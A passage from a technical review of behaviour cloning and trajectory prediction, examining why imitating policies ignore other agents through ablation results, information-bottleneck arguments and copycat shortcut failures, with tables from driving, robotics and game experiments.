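Makansi and colleagues chose three models that were then state of the art. Social-STGCNN represents the scene as a graph that changes over time. PECNet predicts where a person will end up and then fills in the path. Trajectron++ merges information from all neighbours of one type, such as pedestrians, before using it to predict a person's path. Makansi and colleagues also built a variant, Trajectron++Edge, with a deeper network for the person's own past and a separate connection for each neighbour.

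They used four datasets:

- ETH-UCY has 1,536 pedestrians in five outdoor scenes.
- The Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD) has more than 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists, skaters and vehicles, filmed from above at 20 places on a university campus.
- nuScenes has more than 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore.
- SportVU tracks the players and the ball in professional basketball. Makansi and colleagues used 7,000 scenes for training and 100 for testing.

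They measured each trained model's error with all neighbours present, then again after cutting the connections to every neighbour. The distance error is the average gap between the recorded path and the closest of several predicted paths. The log loss is the negative log likelihood of the recorded path. It uses probability densities, which can exceed 1, so it can be negative. PECNet has no log loss because it doesn't output probabilities.

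| Model | Dataset | Distance error, with → without neighbours | Log loss, with → without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | ETH-UCY | 0.45 → 0.45 | −1.05 → −0.95 |
| Trajectron++ | ETH-UCY | 0.30 → 0.31 | −0.33 → −0.33 |
| Trajectron++ | SDD | 1.35 → 1.35 | 1.76 → 1.75 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.52 → 0.50 |
| Trajectron++ | SportVU | 4.86 → 6.62 | 5.99 → 6.77 |
| Trajectron++Edge | ETH-UCY | 0.30 → 0.30 | −0.39 → −0.41 |
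| Trajectron++Edge | SDD | 1.39 → 1.39 | 1.98 → 1.98 |
| Trajectron++Edge | nuScenes | 0.26 → 0.26 | −1.28 → −1.26 |
| Trajectron++Edge | SportVU | 4.78 → 7.49 | 5.97 → 7.19 |
| PECNet | SDD | 9.29 → 9.28 | |
| PECNet | SportVU | 7.95 → 9.78 | |

On streets and campus paths, removing everyone else made almost no difference. The log loss of the two versions of Trajectron++ changed by at most 0.02. Of the six results, three improved without neighbours, one got worse and two stayed the same. But in basketball, the distance error rose by 36% for Trajectron++ and 57% for Trajectron++Edge. The social interaction score, based on Shapley values (each input's contribution to accuracy), was also close to zero everywhere except in basketball, where the player's own past still contributed the most.

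Makansi and colleagues conclude that on the common benchmarks the models use only the past path of the person they are predicting. That is slightly too strong for Social-STGCNN. Without neighbours, the distance error of its closest path stayed the same, but its log loss worsened by 0.10 because it gave worse probabilities to the range of possible paths.

Trajectron++ learned to use neighbours from basketball data but not from traffic data, so its architecture can't be the whole reason it ignored them in traffic. Architecture still affects how much a model gains from neighbours when there is something to learn from them. In basketball, Trajectron++Edge depended on the other players considerably more than the original did. On nuScenes, the same redesign nearly halved the distance error, from 0.49 to 0.26, by making better use of other inputs, but the model still gained almost nothing from neighbours.

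The differences in log loss don't directly measure $I(A;O\mid S)$. That quantity compares the best policy that uses neighbours with the best policy that doesn't, and Makansi and colleagues never trained the second. They point out that this separates their method from a Granger test, which would train a model for each condition. A basketball predictor trained without the other players would probably learn to compensate for some of the missing information, so the increase of 0.78 in Trajectron++'s log loss may overstate how much information the other players provide. An empty court is also unfamiliar to a model that has seen ten players in every scene, which could also raise the loss, although replacing neighbours with random ones gave similar Shapley values. Some of the benefit may come from the ball, which is included among the neighbours and often shows where everyone is about to run.

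The near-zero results also need careful reading, because an average can hide large effects in rare scenes. Suppose 1% of nuScenes scenes involve a real interaction, and seeing the neighbours halves the error in those scenes. The average error would improve by about 0.0025, which disappears when the figures are rounded to two decimals. Makansi and colleagues describe interactions as sparse and short but sometimes crucial, and illustrate this with two basketball scenes. In one, the player's own past accounts for nearly all of the prediction. In the other, a counter-attack, the three main players and the ball all help, and the past contributes relatively little. Predictions in a similar traffic scene could depend just as much on others without visibly changing the average.

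The results support the claim that other agents add little to the average score on ordinary traffic and pedestrian data, but they don't establish why. Basketball players interact in richer ways than people on a pavement, but the basketball predictors also trained on 7,000 scenes with ten players in each, while ETH-UCY has 1,536 pedestrians in total. The pedestrian recordings might contain useful information about neighbours that the models had too few examples to learn. Training on a much smaller sample of basketball would help to separate the effect of richer interactions from that of more data. If the models still learned to use other players, scarcity of data would be a poor explanation for the pedestrian results.

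### Why a network might forgo a small gain

With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation, cloning would produce a policy that uses the opponent whenever $I(A;O\mid S)$ is above zero, even if it is only 0.0001 nats. The information explanation therefore works only if using the opponent also has a drawback that outweighs the small gain.

The information bottleneck, a principle that Tishby and others introduced in 1999, provides one candidate. It looks for a compressed representation of an input that keeps what helps to predict a target and discards the rest. Jost and colleagues use a conditional version, due to Lee and others, for traffic. In the notation used here, with $T$ for the compressed code for the opponent input $O$, it is

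$$\min_T\; -I(A;T\mid S) + \beta\, I(O;T\mid S).$$

The first term is the improvement in predicting the action, negated because the total is minimised. The second is the information the code contains about the opponent, in nats, weighted by $\beta$. An empty code scores zero, so a code that contains information is better only if it improves prediction by more than $\beta$ per nat. The improvement can't be larger than the information the code contains about the opponent, so when $\beta$ is 1 or more, the best code is empty.

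A good code keeps as little as it can. To decide when to shield, a player needs to know whether an attack is coming, but not the opponent's exact position or remaining lives. In the shielding example, the single fact "attack or no attack" takes up 0.61 nats on a critical frame and improves prediction by 0.38. The ratio is 0.62, so this code is worth keeping at any price below that. (A noisier code can be worthwhile at slightly higher prices.)

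If $S$ shows which frames are critical, the rarity of those frames can't by itself explain why a bottleneck would discard information about the opponent. The code can be empty on routine frames and carry information only on critical ones. Making critical frames a hundred times rarer then divides both the average gain and the average amount of information in the code by a hundred, so whether the code is worth keeping doesn't change.

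The argument weakens if critical frames can't be identified from $S$. In a fighting game, the opponent's distance belongs to $O$, so the rest of the observation may only hint that a fight is near. The code must then distinguish the rare attacks from all the other frames, and rare events take more information to signal. The table compares the two extremes, assuming for the second that demonstrators also shield 5% of the time on routine frames.

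| | Critical frames: 5% | Critical frames: 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ reveals them: gain / information kept | 0.0189 / 0.0305 = 0.62 | 0.000189 / 0.000305 = 0.62 |
| $S$ gives no hint: gain / information kept | 0.034 / 0.078 = 0.44 | 0.00036 / 0.00147 = 0.24 |

At a penalty weight of 0.3, a bottleneck would keep the code in three of these four cases and drop it where the critical frames are both very rare and unmarked. Rarity has only a weak effect in that case, since a hundredfold drop in frequency reduced the ratio by slightly less than half.

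### Whether ordinary training compresses at all

Jost and colleagues add a bottleneck to their models as an extra module. Ordinary cloning has no bottleneck term in its loss, so the explanation above applies to it only if training compresses information anyway. Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether it does.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks on a toy problem with 12 binary inputs and a yes-or-no answer. They tracked how much information each layer held about the input and about the answer. Both amounts rose at first as the network learned the task, and then information about the input fell over a much longer period. They attributed this compression to the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which updates the weights using small random samples of data. They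 also suggested that compression was largely why the networks could handle new examples.

Saxe, Dapello, Kolchinsky and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result, then replaced the networks' tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and 1, with the more common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression vanished. They traced the difference to the original experiment's method of measuring information, which sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal intervals that the network itself does not use. As the weights grow during training, tanh outputs crowd into the two end intervals, so the measured information falls even though the exact outputs still differ. They also found the same compression in tanh networks trained without any random sampling, which counts against random sampling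 as the cause.

Later results on compression are mixed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) improved the measurement and found that compression doesn't require an activation function that flattens out. The amount of compression varied widely with the network's random starting weights. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of smaller phases seemed to differ from layer to layer. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to the difficulty of estimating mutual information in networks with many continuous values.

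The most direct recent support for compression comes from language models. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, followed the OLMo2 models through training and found expansion followed by slow compression in the versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The version with 1 billion expanded but then compressed little. Their measure of information is only an estimate, comparable across models on the same text. A cloned game player such as MIMIC, with an internal width of 512, is almost certainly much smaller than any of these models, so the pattern gives little reason to expect strong compression there. The evidence from image networks is also mixed. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well each layer's input could be reconstructed from its output in nine networks. The effect of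 training, relative to random weights, varied across architectures.

Transformers, the networks in Hamelink's Melee player, also work against compression because they add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that such connections tend to preserve information as it passes through the network.

A less famous experiment by Saxe and colleagues is the most relevant to opponent blindness. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 were noise. The network's information about the whole input did not compress, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs first grew and then shrank, while it was still learning from the other 30. So a network can discard particular inputs without compressing overall. However, the discarded inputs were useless on every example, whereas an opponent is useless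 on most frames and vital on a few, so the experiment doesn't show that training removes inputs that help only rarely.

The dispute may also matter less than it seems, because it concerns what hidden layers retain, which the action heads may not use. And compression needn't stop an agent from responding to others. Conklin and colleagues found that late training in the OLMo2 7B model reduced information about the input while maintaining information about the output, at the level of single tokens (words or pieces of words). If cloning compressed a player's observations that well, it would drop the opponent's irrelevant details but keep the attack.

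### How limited data and training can tip the balance

If compression can't explain the penalty for using information about the opponent, limited data is an obvious alternative. A network has to estimate the weights that connect opponent input to its own actions, and errors in those estimates make its predictions on new frames worse. In classical statistics, estimating $k$ extra weights from $n$ independent examples adds about $k/2n$ nats to the expected loss on new data. *MIMIC*'s first layer has $53 \times 512 = 27{,}136$ weights for opponent input. If using that input lowers the loss by 0.019 nats per frame, the reduction exceeds the loss added by estimation errors after about 710,000 frames, or a little over three hours of play.

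Large networks don't follow this rule closely, and consecutive frames of one attack are far from independent, so the real requirement could be much higher. But the rule shows why rarity matters when data is limited. If critical frames were a hundred times rarer, the gain would be a hundred times smaller but the estimation error would be unchanged, so it would take more than 300 hours of data for the gain to offset the error.

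Jost and colleagues found signs of this problem in the predictor QEANet on nuScenes. The harm from unhelpful road users was fairly mild in scenes from the training set, but in new scenes it was much larger and almost cancelled the benefit from the helpful ones. They take this as a hint that the model had overfitted, meaning it had learned accidental patterns involving irrelevant road users in the training data. Such a model would predict new scenes about as well if it ignored all other road users, even though the recordings contain information that a better-trained model could use.

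Many training recipes also include weight decay (L2 regularisation), a penalty on large weights that is meant to reduce overfitting. Chelombiev and colleagues found that it significantly increased compression. A simplified network shows how it could remove a rare response entirely. Suppose an incoming attack affects shielding through two weights, $u$ and $v$, so that the strength of the effect is $uv$. Weight decay adds $\lambda(u^2+v^2)$ to the loss, which is at least $2\lambda|uv|$. If a fraction $r$ of frames is critical, and each unit of strength improves the prediction there by at most $g$ nats, the average gain is at most $r\,g\,|uv|$. The best value of $uv$ is therefore zero unless $rg$ exceeds $2\lambda$. Because the penalty doesn't shrink when attacks are rarer, the network does best not to respond at all to attacks below a certain frequency. If the penalty is weak enough, that threshold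 could be too low to matter.

Even when the best weights use information about the opponent, training may stop before reaching them. Each update follows the average error over a batch of frames, so if one frame in 20 is critical, the critical frames count for only about a twentieth of that average. A response that improves only those frames therefore tends to develop slowly under plain gradient descent, though optimisers that rescale each weight's updates can partly compensate. Engineers often stop training when the loss on held-out recordings levels off, and they can easily mistake an improvement of 0.019 nats spread over thousands of updates for a plateau.

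## The shortcut explanation: the policy's own past stands in for its surroundings

According to the information explanation, a policy ignores its opponent because the opponent adds little to what the rest of the observation already reveals. The shortcut explanation attributes the same behavior to one part of the rest of the observation, the demonstrator's own previous action. The surroundings, including other agents, contain what the policy needs, but the previous action is an easier cue, so the policy learns to rely on it during training. This works while a skilled demonstrator is choosing the actions. Once the policy acts for itself, the previous action is its own, and copying it preserves any mistake.

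The two explanations overlap, because a good shortcut is one reason why $I(A;O\mid S)$ can be small. But they imply different results when an engineer removes the agent's past from the input. If the surroundings add little information, the policy should predict the recordings less well and play no better. If the policy was relying on its past and neglecting useful information in its surroundings, it may predict the recordings less well but play better, as several experiments have found.

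The best opponent-blind policy shields at the right overall rate but at the wrong moments, whereas a policy that copies its own past actions might never raise its shield, or never lower it.

### Why smooth demonstrations reward copying

People and machines rarely change what they are doing from one instant to the next. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured this in 100 hours of driving from CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. Steering and acceleration each ranged from −1 to 1. On 68.8% of time steps, their combined squared change was below 0.001, so the controls moved by less than about 0.03.

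Suppose a driver either brakes or accelerates, and repeats the previous choice on 98% of frames. A policy that gives the previous action a probability of 0.98 has an average loss of

$$-0.98\ln 0.98 - 0.02\ln 0.02 \approx 0.098 \text{ nats}.$$

A policy that uses the view of the road but not its own past, and identifies the right action on 95% of frames with matching confidence, has a loss of about 0.199 nats. This is twice the copying policy's loss, although only the policy that uses the view of the road can drive. When deployed, the copying policy never stops braking if it always takes its most probable action. If it samples from its probabilities instead, it switches actions after 50 frames on average, regardless of the traffic light.

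Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because a demonstrator produced those too, and the previous action predicts the next action just as well there. The copying policy has learned a pattern that holds in all recorded play but stops being useful when no demonstrator is present, so it hasn't overfitted in the usual sense.

Shorter time steps make copying the previous action more accurate. Hamelink's Melee player predicts a sixtieth of a second ahead, and human fingers can't move far in that time. *MIMIC* also receives the previous controller state directly. Melee players seem to need some of that history to play well, so removing it is not an obvious fix. A policy that receives only images can often infer the previous action from how its body or car moved between two frames.

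### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives a view of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same view with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road it brakes only if the light is already on, which happens only if it is already braking. The second network has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

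A policy fails through causal confusion when it treats something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's actions as their cause. Oddly, giving such a policy extra information makes it perform worse.

To produce the effect deliberately, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in five tasks: MountainCar, a small control problem about driving a car up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number drawn on the screen. The comparison policies had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, but they received random noise instead of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and screens without the number in the Atari games.

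Policies that could see their previous action needed far more demonstrations to play as well as policies that could not, and some never did. In Pong, the policy that saw its previous action as a number on the screen had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored fewer points. A shortage of data does not easily explain the lower score, because the extra input improved prediction on those held-out demonstrations.

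They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in which nobody planted the cue. It compared two policies in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, only one of which received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

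The spread between runs was wide, especially for collisions, but all three driving measures favoured the policy with less information.

To remove the shortcut, de Haan and colleagues proposed using interventions to find out which inputs matter. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs by hiding a random subset on each example, so with $n$ inputs the network represents $2^n$ policies. They then chose among the subsets in either of two ways. In the first, they ran policies with different subsets, recorded each one's total reward, and used linear regression to estimate how much each input helped. In the second, they asked the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagreed most.

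Playing episodes worked better. Within tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, it came close to the performance of a policy that had never seen its past actions. On Pong and UpNDown it matched such a policy, once a separate network had compressed the screen into a few dozen numbers. Asking the expert helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. Both methods need something that pure cloning doesn't, either a reward or an expert who can answer questions.

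In Pong, the inputs selected for the policy kept information about the ball and both paddles and discarded the number. The experiment didn't test whether moving the opponent's paddle would change the policy's actions.

A measurement in the paper's appendix also complicates the information explanation. In MountainCar, the two variables that determined the expert's action shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with it, and the planted previous action shared 0.65. Once the previous state and action were known, all three shared less than 0.03 bits with it. The car's present state follows exactly from its previous state and action, so knowing it adds no information, even though the expert is responding to it. A conditional mutual information near zero therefore doesn't show that a demonstrator ignored a variable, because the variable may have been predictable from the past. An opponent is less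 predictable than the car's motion, so the effect should be weaker in a fight.

### Cars that stop and never restart

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found the same failure in a policy that received no history, only one camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a car standing at a red light nearly always stayed still on the next frame, so low speed predicted no acceleration. The trained policy stopped too often and then had trouble moving off again. They call this the inertia problem, and attributed a failed drive to it if the car stayed still, without trying to accelerate, for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out.

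The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data. On most tests, the best policy was trained on 10 hours of recordings rather than 50 or 100. The extra hours mostly added ordinary driving, including more examples of stationary cars staying stationary.

Their remedy keeps the car's speed as an input but also trains the network to predict it from the image. This should push the visual part of the network to learn features that explain a car's speed, such as a clear road or a red light. Success in dense traffic rose from 28% to 42% in the training town and from 13% to 24% in a new town with new weather, though some cars still stopped permanently.

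The improved policy completed 97% of drives in an empty town, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. Dense traffic makes driving harder in any case, with more to hit and more occasions to stop, so the drop doesn't show that the policy ignored other cars. Codevilla and colleagues also noticed that the policy reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the training data, so it did respond to at least some vehicles. When they trained the same network twice with different random seeds, one version ran into other vehicles more often and the other tended to stop for no good reason, so chance in training can evidently determine which fault dominates.

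Speed is one part of what driving researchers call ego status, meaning the car's own motion. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* found that a planner given only ego status can match leading planners on recorded drives, so the recordings must contain a powerful shortcut. That doesn't by itself show that planners with cameras rely on this shortcut. Testing that would require disturbing such a planner's camera images and ego status separately and comparing the effects.

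Ego status is also useful to the policy. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) trained a driving policy on single images and tested it in CARLA's densest traffic. The policy completed 42.7% of drives with the car's speed in its input and 9.2% without it. A driver needs to know how fast it is going, so engineers have to keep the useful part of that information while preventing the policy from simply repeating its current speed.

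### Six robots and an adversary

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* named and measured the copycat problem. Its six tasks use robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The ant, half-cheetah, hopper, humanoid and two-legged walker have to move forward, and the reacher, an arm, has to touch a target. Each cloned policy received the joint positions from the last two frames and had to infer velocities from the difference between them. It could also infer its previous action from the same difference.

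To measure repetition, the experimenters trained a small network to predict each of a policy's actions from the previous nine. A low prediction error means that the actions mostly continue what came before. On the walker, the error was 0.0247 for the expert and 0.0046 for its clone. The clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six tasks, and where the gap was largest, the clone tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. One walker clone fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some half-cheetah clones never started to move.

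The remedy splits the policy into an encoder $E$, which turns the two frames into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary $D$, tries to recover the previous action from the features, and the encoder learns to defeat it. Removing everything about the previous action would do harm, because the current action is so similar to it. The adversary therefore receives the current action too, and can improve its guess only if the features say something about the previous action that the current one does not. The training objective is

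$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t),a_t\big) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(e_t,a_t),a_{t-1}\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The first term is the ordinary cloning loss. The second is the adversary's prediction error, which $D$ is trained to reduce and $E$ is trained to increase. The third is an information bottleneck, which penalizes the encoder for all the information it passes on.

| Average reward over five training runs | Cloned from two frames | With the adversary and bottleneck | Expert |
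|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Half-cheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

Reward rose on every task, and on the walker it more than doubled, from 592 to 1,296. The walker also stopped repeating itself. Its repetition error rose to 0.0307, meaning its actions were slightly less predictable than the expert's. The humanoid barely improved, so copying can't have been its main difficulty.

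Not every part of the method mattered on every task. On the walker, the method did just as well (1,310) when the adversary did not receive the current action, although that version was the weakest of the partial methods on four of the six tasks. The bottleneck alone raised the walker's reward to 962. On these robots, the bottleneck seems to have discarded mostly unhelpful information about the past, though a bottleneck might also lead a policy to drop information about a rarely relevant opponent, as the information explanation supposes.

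The hopper is the clearest case of worse prediction accompanying better performance. The policy trained with the adversary but no bottleneck had more than ten times the error of ordinary cloning in predicting the expert's next action, yet its reward was more than twice as high. Choosing between the two by validation loss would have favored ordinary cloning, even though its hopper falls over sooner.

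### Remedies for policies that see images

The adversary works less well on images. Chuang and colleagues compared it with several other remedies in dense CARLA traffic. Each policy attempted 25 routes in each of four kinds of weather, and none received the car's speed.

| Policy | Routes completed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 |
| Current and recent images | 34.1 |
| Recent images, with the adversary | 31.2 |
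| Recent images, with history dropout | 35.6 |
| Recent images, with keyframe weighting | 41.9 |
| Residual action prediction | 52.0 |

History dropout, which *ChauffeurNet* introduced for driving, randomly hides past observations during training so that the policy can't depend on them. It changed almost nothing in this comparison. Similarly, in Wen and colleagues' own CARLA tests, it raised success only from 33.0% to 34.0%. The policy still sees its past on many training examples, and can presumably keep copying it on those.

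Another approach, past-action leakage regularisation, penalises the features for information they retain about the previous action beyond what the current action reveals. It targets the same quantity as the adversary but uses a statistical penalty instead of training networks against each other.

Keyframe weighting changes how much each training frame counts, without changing the inputs. Wen and colleagues first train a small network to predict the expert's action from earlier actions alone. Frames where this network fails, such as the moment when a waiting car moves off, then get a larger weight in the cloning loss. In their tests with the car's speed as an input, weighting raised the success rate in dense traffic from 33.0% to 43.4% for a policy that saw recent images, which only matched the 42.7% of a policy that saw a single image. Without speed as an input, weighting helped just as much,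 and the weighted policy beat the single-image policy 36.8% to 9.2%. Very large weights make the policy fit ordinary frames so badly that it sometimes fails to stay in its lane.

Keyframes are an imperfect substitute for critical frames when the problem is opponent blindness. In a fighting game, a player's action changes with every move of a practised combo, whatever the opponent does, and weighting keyframes would emphasise all those changes. It might also miss moments when the right response to an attack is to keep holding the shield.

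Residual action prediction limits what the policy can learn from the past. One network receives the recent images and predicts only the change in action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. Copying the previous action doesn't help with this, because that action has already been subtracted from the target. A second network chooses the action from the current image and the first network's features. The second network's errors aren't used to train the first, so they can't turn those features back into a record of the previous action. When those errors also train the first network, the number of completed routes falls from 52 to 45.

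Chuang and colleagues also checked directly whether their policies were copying. They picked moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, then replaced every earlier image with a copy of the current one, so the car seemed to have been standing still. The ordinary policy then chose to stop in 40.9% of cases, the policy with keyframe weighting in 23.0%, and the one with residual prediction in 16.2%. The current image was unchanged, so the apparent loss of motion must have caused the switch. But repeating the image also freezes the other cars, so some of the stops may have been a reasonable reaction to what looked like halted traffic.

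### Blocking one shortcut can open another

All these remedies assume that the engineer knows what the policy is copying. *AERO-VPA* (Lee, 2026) shows how that assumption can fail. Lee trained a policy to fly a drone through simulated forests, using about 5.5 million frames of flights by a planner that knew where every tree was. On held-out frames, the policy's velocity commands were typically within 0.02 m/s of the planner's, but it failed all 60 missions when it flew the drone itself.

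Lee then replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame and measured how much the commanded velocity changed. For comparison, the planner's commands on two random frames differ by a median of 1.13 m/s.

| Median change in command (m/s) after swapping | Last command | Measured velocity | Image | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs available | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Last command withheld | | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
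| Last command and velocity withheld | | | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The first policy mostly copied its last command. A policy that didn't receive the last command copied its measured velocity, which is nearly the same number, and still ignored the trees and the destination. Only the policy that received neither input responded to the trees and the destination, and its prediction error on recordings was much larger, at 0.31 m/s.

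The policy that responded to the trees still flew poorly, completing 24 of 180 missions. It had also been trained with DAgger, in which the planner supplies the right command for situations from earlier policies' flights. An earlier DAgger policy with all its inputs completed 38, a difference small enough to be chance. Two milder remedies did no better. Hiding the last command and the velocity on half the training frames reduced the policy's dependence on velocity but not on the last command, and keyframe weighting left both dependences in place.

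The effect of the swaps also depended on which flights the states came from. On the planner's recorded flights, replacing the image changed the first DAgger policy's command by a median of 0.02 m/s. On that policy's own flights, the median change was 0.17 m/s, and a tenth of the changes exceeded 1.41 m/s. A policy can evidently rely on a shortcut where it works and use more of its surroundings elsewhere, so experimenters should run swaps on states that the policy itself reaches. Lee trained each version only once and works for the company that developed the system, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the switch from command to velocity is too large for that to matter much.

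### Why the easier cue wins

Wen and colleagues offer an account that needs no flaw in the training procedure. Suppose a copying policy is right everywhere except on a fraction $\epsilon$ of frames where the expert changes action, and has a squared error of 1 on each of those. Its average error is then $\epsilon$. Training will prefer it to the policy that would earn the most reward whenever

$$\text{error of the best-playing policy on the recordings} > \epsilon.$$

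If the expert changes action on 1% of frames, a policy that is off by slightly more than 0.1 on every frame does worse on the recordings than the copier, even if it never misses a green light. Noisy demonstrations and cluttered images raise the left side of the inequality, and smoother demonstrations lower the right. The paper acknowledges that the argument isn't fully rigorous, since some third policy might both play well and beat the copier on the recordings.

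Simplicity bias would explain why training could miss such a policy. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, even when a complicated one would predict better. A network can repeat the last controller state with little more than a direct connection from input to output, but to respond to a punch it must combine the distance between the players, the way each is facing and the move each has begun.

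Gradient starvation describes what happens once the network has found the simple pattern. With a cross-entropy loss and two possible actions, each frame pushes on the weight of a helpful cue in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy already gives to the right action. Take the driver who repeats the previous action on 98% of frames, and suppose that the surroundings always reveal the right action. At the start $p$ is 0.5 everywhere, so the average push towards using the surroundings is 0.5. Once the policy has learned to copy, the push is

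$$0.98\times 0.02 + 0.02\times 0.98 \approx 0.039,$$

about 13 times weaker. The surroundings are still the better cue, since they are right every time, but the shortcut has used up most of the error from which the network could have learned about them. The push never reaches zero, so in this simple model enough further training would eventually correct the policy. Engineers may well stop before then.

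None of these experiments measured gradients, but one result of Wen and colleagues is hard to explain without some failure of this kind. In the version of CARLA without the car's speed, the policy trained with keyframe weights had a lower unweighted error than the policy trained to minimise that error, even on the training data. Ordinary training had therefore missed a better solution by its own measure. Wen and colleagues suspect that the weights steered the optimiser away from a shortcut. With the speed in the input, the keyframe policy had a slightly higher error on recordings but drove better. That fits the inequality instead, so the weights seem to have fixed a different problem in each case.

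### Another agent, or only a changing scene

A policy that copies its own past behavior is slow to respond to anything new, such as a traffic light or an opponent, but much of the evidence concerns only the agent's own motion or fixed scenery.

| | No other agent | Other agents present |
|---|---|---|
| de Haan and colleagues | MountainCar, Hopper | Pong, Enduro, UpNDown |
| *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* | All six tasks | |
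| Codevilla and colleagues | Empty town | Regular and dense traffic |
| Wen and colleagues | Three robot tasks | Dense traffic |
| Chuang and colleagues | Robot tasks | Regular and dense traffic |
| Lee | All forest flights | |

Even the traffic experiments mostly count completed drives, which also depend on lights, lanes and bends, so individual cases are more informative. In one CARLA scene from Wen and colleagues, the ordinary policy sped into a slower car ahead, while the one trained with keyframe weights slowed down in time. Chuang and colleagues show a policy that stopped for a pedestrian and never moved again, and in another drive failed to stop behind a vehicle. Their own policy handled both situations. These are selected examples, but each involves another road user, and in each the failing policy kept doing what it was already doing.

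*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring the response to other cars, because it counts both collisions and inertia failures. A car driving at constant speed can't suffer from inertia, because it never stops, but it hit another vehicle in 71% of tasks. Two existing imitation planners got stuck in 40% and 42% of tasks and collided in another 25% and 35%. In the new system, a separate network sets the speed from an overhead image of the nearby traffic. This system got stuck in 6% of tasks and collided in 14%, so both failures were less frequent than with either existing planner.

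Samsami and colleagues credit the improvement to their method of selecting causes. The method compressed the image into 128 variables and used a Granger test to keep two, both related to the car in front. But a version that kept all 128 failed in 22% of tasks, compared with 20% for the version that kept two. Most of the improvement therefore came from something else, probably from choosing the speed by looking at other cars. Looking at other cars was not enough by itself, since a version that compressed the image differently got stuck in 77% of tasks.

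No experiment in this group changed only the other agent and compared how much policies responded with and without access to their own past. Lee's table makes this comparison for trees and destinations. A similar table for a cloned Melee player, with a column added for the opponent's current move, would test the shortcut explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the numbers in that column should be larger for players that can't see their own recent actions.

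## The contrary finding: policies use other agents, but unreliably

Several studies of traffic predictors, which forecast motion but never act, found that removing other road users from a scene changes the forecasts a good deal. This conflicts with the information and shortcut explanations, which both assume that an imitating agent barely reacts to anyone else. However, the changes often have little to do with which road users mattered to the driver. Such a model meets the third of the four claims, that its output depends on other agents, but not the fourth, that the dependence goes in the right direction. An average can hide the difference between a model that misuses other agents and one that ignores them.

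### How a zero average can hide a strong reaction

Suppose an experimenter deletes every other road user from four scenes and records how much two imaginary predictors' errors change, in metres.

| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Average change | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that ignores others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor that misuses others | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

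On average, neither predictor gains anything from seeing other people. The last column tells them apart. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CausalAgents*, introduced this measure after noticing that deleting road users often improved a forecast. With $e_i$ for the error in scene $i$ and $e_i'$ for the error after the deletion, it is

$$\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i' - e_i|.$$

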